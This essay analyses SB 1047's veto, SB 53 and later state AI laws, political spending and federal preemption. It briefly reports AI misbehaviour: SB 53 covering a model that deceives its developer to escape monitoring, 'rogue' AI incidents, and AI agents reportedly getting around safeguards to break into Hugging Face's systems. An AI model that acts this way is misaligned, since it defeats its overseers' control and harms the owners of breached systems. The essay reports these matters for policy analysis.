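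Ng welcomed Newsom's standard of evidence, arguing in a magazine column that laws should rest on evidence of "actual or imminent harms, not conjecture". Applied strictly to catastrophes, that standard would mean waiting for one to happen or nearly happen, which Newsom had said the state should not do. Tests of what models can do would be more workable evidence, since they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

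The supporters had little such evidence in 2024. Wiener told KQED that these were "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today". This shows that some people want to cause such harms, but not that AI models would help them much. The AI company employees' warning that models "may soon" pose severe risks was a forecast. It was reasonable to legislate on a forecast when the possible harm was so large and the main duties were to test and to plan, but Newsom had grounds for saying the evidence was thin.

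He also followed up on this objection by commissioning a report from AI experts, which he described in a May 2026 executive order as "empirical, science-based analysis". He signed SB 53 after the report appeared. R Street, a free-market think tank, had taken the veto message at face value, but its *California's AI Contradiction* criticised an executive order he issued in March 2026 for imposing stringent standards without the analysis he had demanded of SB 1047.

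Ball thought the veto wise because the bill attempted too much, a reason Newsom did not give. It combined liability, identity checks on data centre customers, a new auditing industry with a regulator, whistleblower protections and a public computing project. By Ball's account, only liability got significant public debate. He was largely right about the customer checks. Anthropic had objected to them, but they played little part in the letters to Newsom. This is a good argument for considering the provisions separately, but it does not show that any of them was harmful.

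### What share prices can show

Supporters of the bill thought the stock market's reaction to the veto was a test of Newsom's fear that the bill would hurt the industry. If SB 1047 threatened AI companies, their shares should have risen after he vetoed it. The market was closed on the Sunday of the veto, and on Monday the shares of NVIDIA, the chip maker TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, about the same as the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies. Zvi concluded that the bill could not have had a substantial effect on the industry as a whole. He put most weight on NVIDIA because it sells chips to AI developers of all kinds and would suffer from any general slowdown.

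The day before the veto, prediction markets still gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, which weakens an objection opponents could raise, that investors expected the veto and share prices already reflected it. If investors thought the law would destroy a share *D* of a company's value, and gave it a chance *p* of being signed, the company's share price should have been about *p* × *D* lower before the decision and risen by about that much after the veto. With *p* at one third, the expected rise was a third of *D*.

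The trouble is that share prices move every day for other reasons. Assume that a volatile stock such as NVIDIA has a daily standard deviation of 3 percent, meaning that moves of up to about 3 percent in either direction are ordinary. A common rule is to treat a move as unusual only if it exceeds two standard deviations, here 6 percent. For the veto to cause a rise of 6 percent, the expected damage would have had to be about 18 percent:

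*D* = 6% ÷ ⅓ = 18%

Investors could have expected the bill to cut the company's value by 9 percent, or $270 billion for a company worth $3 trillion, and the veto would still have produced a rise of only 3 percent. Rises of that size are common.

Averaging several companies and comparing them with the index makes the test more sensitive. If this halved the noise, the test could detect damage of about 9 percent. But the index contains some of the same companies, so the comparison would also hide part of any effect. The test would be weaker if investors thought a signature less likely than prediction market prices implied. With a 10 percent chance of signature and the original 3 percent volatility, only damage above 60 percent would be detectable.

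Supporters cited Uber in reply to doubts that a single state law could move share prices. In November 2020 California voters passed Proposition 22, which let ride-hailing companies keep treating their drivers as contractors, and supporters said Uber's stock then rose 35 percent. Reports from the time give much lower figures. *Uber and Lyft shares soar after a California labor-protections vote* (Wahba, 2020) gives a rise of 12 percent before the market opened, and Bloomberg's *Uber, Lyft Jump After Winning California Vote Over Drivers* gives a rise of as much as 18 percent during the day. The stock closed 14.6 percent higher, according to BuyShares, an investment website. The 35 percent may refer to a longer period, but it is more than twice the gain on the day, and some of that gain may have come from the presidential election held at the same time.

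The corrected figure still shows that a California measure can noticeably move a company's shares when it determines whether the company can keep its business model. Shares would have jumped similarly after the SB 1047 veto only if investors had expected the bill to destroy roughly 40 percent of a company's value. The flat prices are therefore good evidence against the most extreme predictions, such as the collapse of California's AI industry, but they don't show that the bill was harmless. They are weakest as evidence about start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which had publicly traded shares.

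### Doubt, donors and ambition

Zvi saw three likely explanations for the veto if the reasons in Newsom's veto message were not the real ones: Newsom thought the bill would hurt the industry, he gave in to lobbying, or he was thinking of his presidential ambitions. More than one could be true. The first would make the argument about small models misleading, but it would be a respectable reason for a veto.

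Newsom probably had sincere doubts about the bill, since he voiced some of them before he decided. At Dreamforce he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and described some other AI bills as "more surgical", and he repeated both themes in the veto message. His sympathy for business also long predates SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) recalled that he became interested in government partly because San Francisco had made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation and often fights him over technology, thought he believed that even smart regulation slows innovation.

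Leicht accepted that the stated reasons might be political messaging, but he warned that dismissing them completely would be an overcorrection, especially those with no obvious political benefit. Few voters care how a law measures computing power, so Newsom must have had some reason to bring it up, perhaps because it influenced him or because he thought it would persuade others. The argument is a better reason to take his doubts about the threshold seriously than his professed concern about small models, which does not appear in reports of what he said at Dreamforce.

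Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the bill could still be changed. If Newsom's office never offered any, the reasons in his veto message are less convincing. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks. The Los Angeles Times reported that he said he had proposed amendments to that bill, which were not accepted. So he sometimes negotiated over bills he disliked, but Wiener's account suggests that he never asked for SB 1047 to cover small models or to take account of how people used AI.

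The suspicion about donors centres on Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor. The Los Angeles Times reported that Conway was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall vote. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) named him among the bill's influential opponents. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece from a newsletter on AI policy, added that Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. It also said that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist.

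These reports show that opponents of the bill had access to Newsom and that he had reason to be grateful to one of them. They do not show what Conway said to him or whether it changed his mind. Newsom also signed bills that the industry opposed, including one in 2024 that restricted "addictive feeds" for children. Donors probably influenced him more because he already knew, liked and listened to them than because they bought his decision, but no public evidence shows how much they mattered.

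Political ambition is the hardest explanation to test, because it could have led Newsom either to sign the bill or to veto it. Transformer argued that a future presidential candidate could not risk alienating rich donors, but also that the veto was a miscalculation because voters wanted AI regulation. Ball noticed that the veto seemed timed to attract little attention, and Zvi took this as a sign that Newsom knew the bill was popular. The approaching deadline is a simpler explanation for the timing.

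By September 2026 Newsom was a presumptive presidential candidate, and he revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he did so amid alarm over incidents of AI systems going rogue. His executive order asked experts to consider independent audits and a "kill switch" for AI, but it did not yet require a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). He may have been waiting for evidence, but it is equally plausible that he was responding to voters' worries as a candidate. Other Democratic contenders were taking up the issue that same week (Curi, *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, 2026). It had also become safer for him to act, since OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the state's new laws on independent verification and the leading laboratories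 were already working towards kill switches.

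## What did safety writers conclude about strategy, and were they right?

Supporters of SB 1047 argued about the veto mainly on LessWrong, in newsletters and on X. A notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, thanked everyone who had written to Newsom. It asked them to say publicly that they were disappointed, so that politicians would take this into account next time. The Alignment Forum, which has a technical focus, does not appear to have carried any post on the veto.

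Much of what these writers said about strategy was a prediction about the next bill. The test came on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

### The law that followed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to advise him on rules for frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had written against the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Supporters of the bill expected little from the group. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared Newsom's promise of better rules to O.J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer.

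The group published its final report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June 2025. The report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, but it endorsed no bill. The phrase had already appeared in Kohler and Klaus's *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), published nine days after the veto. They used it to describe the part of SB 1047 they most wanted to keep, which would let companies experiment freely as long as they met a compulsory minimum of openness and care. Klaus later helped write the group's report.

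The group also addressed Newsom's complaint about missing evidence. It wrote that, even since its March 2025 draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction, as had the evidence behind concerns about loss of control. Alexander's suspicion was wrong, because a group co-led by an opponent of SB 1047 gave Wiener the basis for another bill.

The table compares SB 1047's final text with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

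| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Kept |
| Second test | Training cost above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Changed |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | The same, now called a "frontier AI framework" | Kept |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None | Dropped |
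| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors | Dropped |
| New models | Developer keeps records of its tests | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments | Strengthened |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly weakened |
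| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Narrowed |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, 30% for later violations, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm | Lower, but easier to impose |
| Checks on data centre customers | Required | None | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | None | Dropped |
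| CalCompute | Planned, if funded | The same | Kept |

Suppose a large company spends $150 million on computing for a model and then ignores its own safety plan, and people die. Under SB 1047 the attorney general could have sought $15 million for a first violation, plus damages. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million. If nobody is hurt, SB 53 is stricter, because the attorney general can still seek the $1 million, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed only an injunction unless there was an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a company with revenue below $500 million that trains the same model does not need a safety plan. It must publish a short report covering facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, and it must report serious incidents and must not retaliate against whistleblowers.

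The legislature acknowledged Newsom's point about small models only in its findings, which state that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

The loss of the reasonable-care standard matters less than it appears. As Kohler and Klaus pointed out, developers already owe reasonable care under the common law of torts, and SB 53 leaves that duty in place. Victims can still sue after a disaster, but the state won't have the power SB 1047 would have given it to act on a lack of care before a disaster happens. The change to incident reporting is more worrying. Theft of a model now counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report a theft until someone had used the model to do harm. SB 53 does add one kind of incident that is reportable without an injury, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and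 so materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

Anthropic supported SB 53, which resembles what the company had asked for in July 2024, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But SB 53 omits the liability Anthropic had proposed for a defective plan that contributed to a catastrophe.

SB 53 was stronger for part of the summer. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) set out amendments that would have required annual audits from 2030. A second analysis by the committee, dated 11 September, listed changes made "to address opposition concerns". These removed the audit requirement and whistleblower protection for contractors, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

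New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million and restores the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, by Representative Daniel Didech, restores the audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

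### Compromise or a popular front

The sharpest disagreement after the veto was about whom to ally with. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join "a popular front" behind one large bill that would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Dean Ball took the question, along with similar remarks, as a threat of revenge.

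Ball thought the plan might well work but hoped nobody would try it. In Hyperdimensional, he described safety advocates as mostly optimistic about technology and sceptical of heavy state intervention, and thought it would be a loss to the world if they became a generic anti-technology movement. He suggested considering SB 1047's parts separately: audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. He thought serious work on any one of these would probably produce something sensible.

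Alexander was unconvinced. He wrote that supporters had already weakened SB 1047 considerably, and that the industry had ignored the concessions and misdescribed the bill. In his view, Ball had to show that a slightly weaker version would win over some opponents. He answered Ball with a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise", and proposed comparing what Ball's side and the socialists had to offer and taking the better deal.

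Alexander had not expected the left to be interested, but the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs both covered the bill sympathetically. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, wrote that he no longer thought most claims about AI's disruptive power were hype. Alexander guessed that many socialists had honestly believed safety advocates were working for the technology companies, and that the fight over SB 1047 had shown otherwise. He admitted that the Jacobin article was weaker evidence than it looked, because its author, Garrison Lovely, was an effective altruist.

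Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Ball. He was willing to accept stricter rules on deepfakes or copyright than he preferred for the sake of a coalition, but he thought it wrong to support a harmful bill in order to harm the industry.

Ball's advice has held up well. Two of his three parts, transparency and whistleblower protection, became law in SB 53, and the third became law in Illinois. Wiener did not separate the parts as cleanly as Ball suggested, since SB 53 also included incident reporting and CalCompute, but it dropped SB 1047's liability rules and customer checks.

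Alexander's challenge also has an answer, though it is awkward for both men. SB 53, the weaker bill, did not win over most of the organised opposition. In September 2025 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed it unless it was amended, although some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The bill did win over Newsom, whose signature was the one that mattered, but that took much deeper cuts than the slight further weakening Alexander had imagined.

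The alliance with the left survived without the omnibus bill. Labour groups supported SB 53 alongside safety organisations and got three of the fourteen seats on the body that would plan CalCompute, a small concession compared with what Ball had feared.

### Forecasts that came true

Alexander's most definite forecast was that supporters would get "the actual policy victory" the next year or, failing that, in one of the two years after. He reasoned that about 65 percent of Californians and an even larger share of the legislature were already on his side. The law came the next year.

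Alexander's reasoning was weaker than his forecast. Supporters had the same public and legislative majorities in 2024, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. The important changes were that SB 53 required less and that Newsom could cite a report from his own experts. It is also debatable whether SB 53 was the victory Alexander had in mind, since a supporter who cared most about audits or the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases got neither.

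Leicht was right that opposition would become better organised. He argued that safety advocates had a head start in 2024 while their opponents were still mobilising, and that any later proposal would meet resistance from the beginning. In August 2025 a network called Leading the Future launched with around $100 million to support light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors included the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It worked through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

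Leicht did not foresee that campaigners for stronger safeguards would also get money. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a rival network, Public First, campaigned for such safeguards with significant backing from Anthropic, and that Anthropic's chief executive gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Both networks had an arm for each party, so the split he predicted was more within the industry than between Democrats and Republicans.

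Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge, working from federal records, put the total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may therefore have stopped Bores, who wrote an AI law, without preventing a candidate with a similar position from winning.

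After that the networks became cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

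These results support only limited conclusions. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so Republicans backed by AI money might have lost even without it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that voter anger over data centres helped shape important races, but a voter angry about a data centre may have no opinion about safety plans. The results show that sponsoring AI laws need not end a political career. San Francisco elected Wiener to Pelosi's old seat in Congress over a candidate she had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

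### Forecasts that failed

Zvi thought SB 1047 was probably the lightest and most carefully written bill the industry would ever see. He warned that opponents who preferred to regulate how AI is used would come to regret it. His first prediction proved wrong within a year, when Newsom signed SB 53, which asks less of developers in most respects. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, despite what Newsom had said about uses in his veto message.

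Zvi had written that Newsom might still come around, and that supporters might return with a better version of the same approach. But he wrongly thought the only other choices were European-style regulation or almost nothing. The European-style regulation he feared already included the approach he wanted. A LessWrong reader questioned his view at the time, pointing out that the EU's AI Act also has a compute threshold.

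Another reader suggested that companies had fought such a mild bill because once a law defines terms such as "compute threshold", later laws can build on them. The reader compared this to a fire code for restaurants, which is easier to write when the law already recognises restaurants. This theory has proved more accurate than Zvi's forecast. SB 53 put a definition of "frontier model" into California law, and Wiener's office says New York built on it.

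Leicht was especially worried about the compute threshold. He expected opponents of any future bill to quote Newsom's criticism of it, and he thought its defenders would need much better arguments. But SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The committee did add a revenue test, but it said this was to spare smaller start-ups, whereas Leicht worried that computing power is a poor measure of danger. State officials must now review the definition every year, though only the legislature can change it. Leicht was also too pessimistic in thinking that 2024 was the easiest chance safety legislation would get, since three states passed laws in the next two years.

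### Too early to judge

Zvi also begged supporters not to put the issue to a direct vote through a ballot measure. One reader questioned this, noting that people who normally distrusted regulation had made an exception for SB 1047 because so much was at stake. The reader saw no reason not to do the same for ballot measures, especially as this one would probably pass easily. SB 53 made the question less pressing. The reader may have been right about the public mood, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, but those measures did not address how companies test their models.

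Leicht's warning about other governments is harder to check. He expected politicians elsewhere to argue that if even California found safety rules too costly, they could not afford them either. New York and Illinois were not deterred, and a year later California was no longer an example of a state that had rejected such rules. He also thought foreign governments would doubt that California would help enforce their rules against its own companies. That would become clear only if one of them asked California to help stop a dangerous training run.

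The biggest uncertainty is whether Congress will override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but in exchange it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Later that month, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

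If something like the Senate draft becomes law, Zvi's warning will look more accurate than it does now, because the industry will have avoided a mild state bill only to face a federal government that can stop releases. If Congress overrides state laws and replaces them with little, most of what safety advocates have won since the veto will disappear. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

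The sponsors of the state laws no longer think legislation can keep up. On 3 September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's AI agents had got around safeguards and broken into Hugging Face's systems, five legislators, including Wiener, Bores and Didech, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", under which the companies would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research had overtaken it, and third parties could verify their compliance. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stressed that the pact would not replace government action.

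The legislators did not specify how to measure the pace or who would check it. They were also asking for a voluntary agreement, and in 2024 supporters had defended SB 1047 partly by arguing that companies can abandon voluntary promises. Independent verification would make violations of the pact easier to notice, but the statement proposed no penalty for them.
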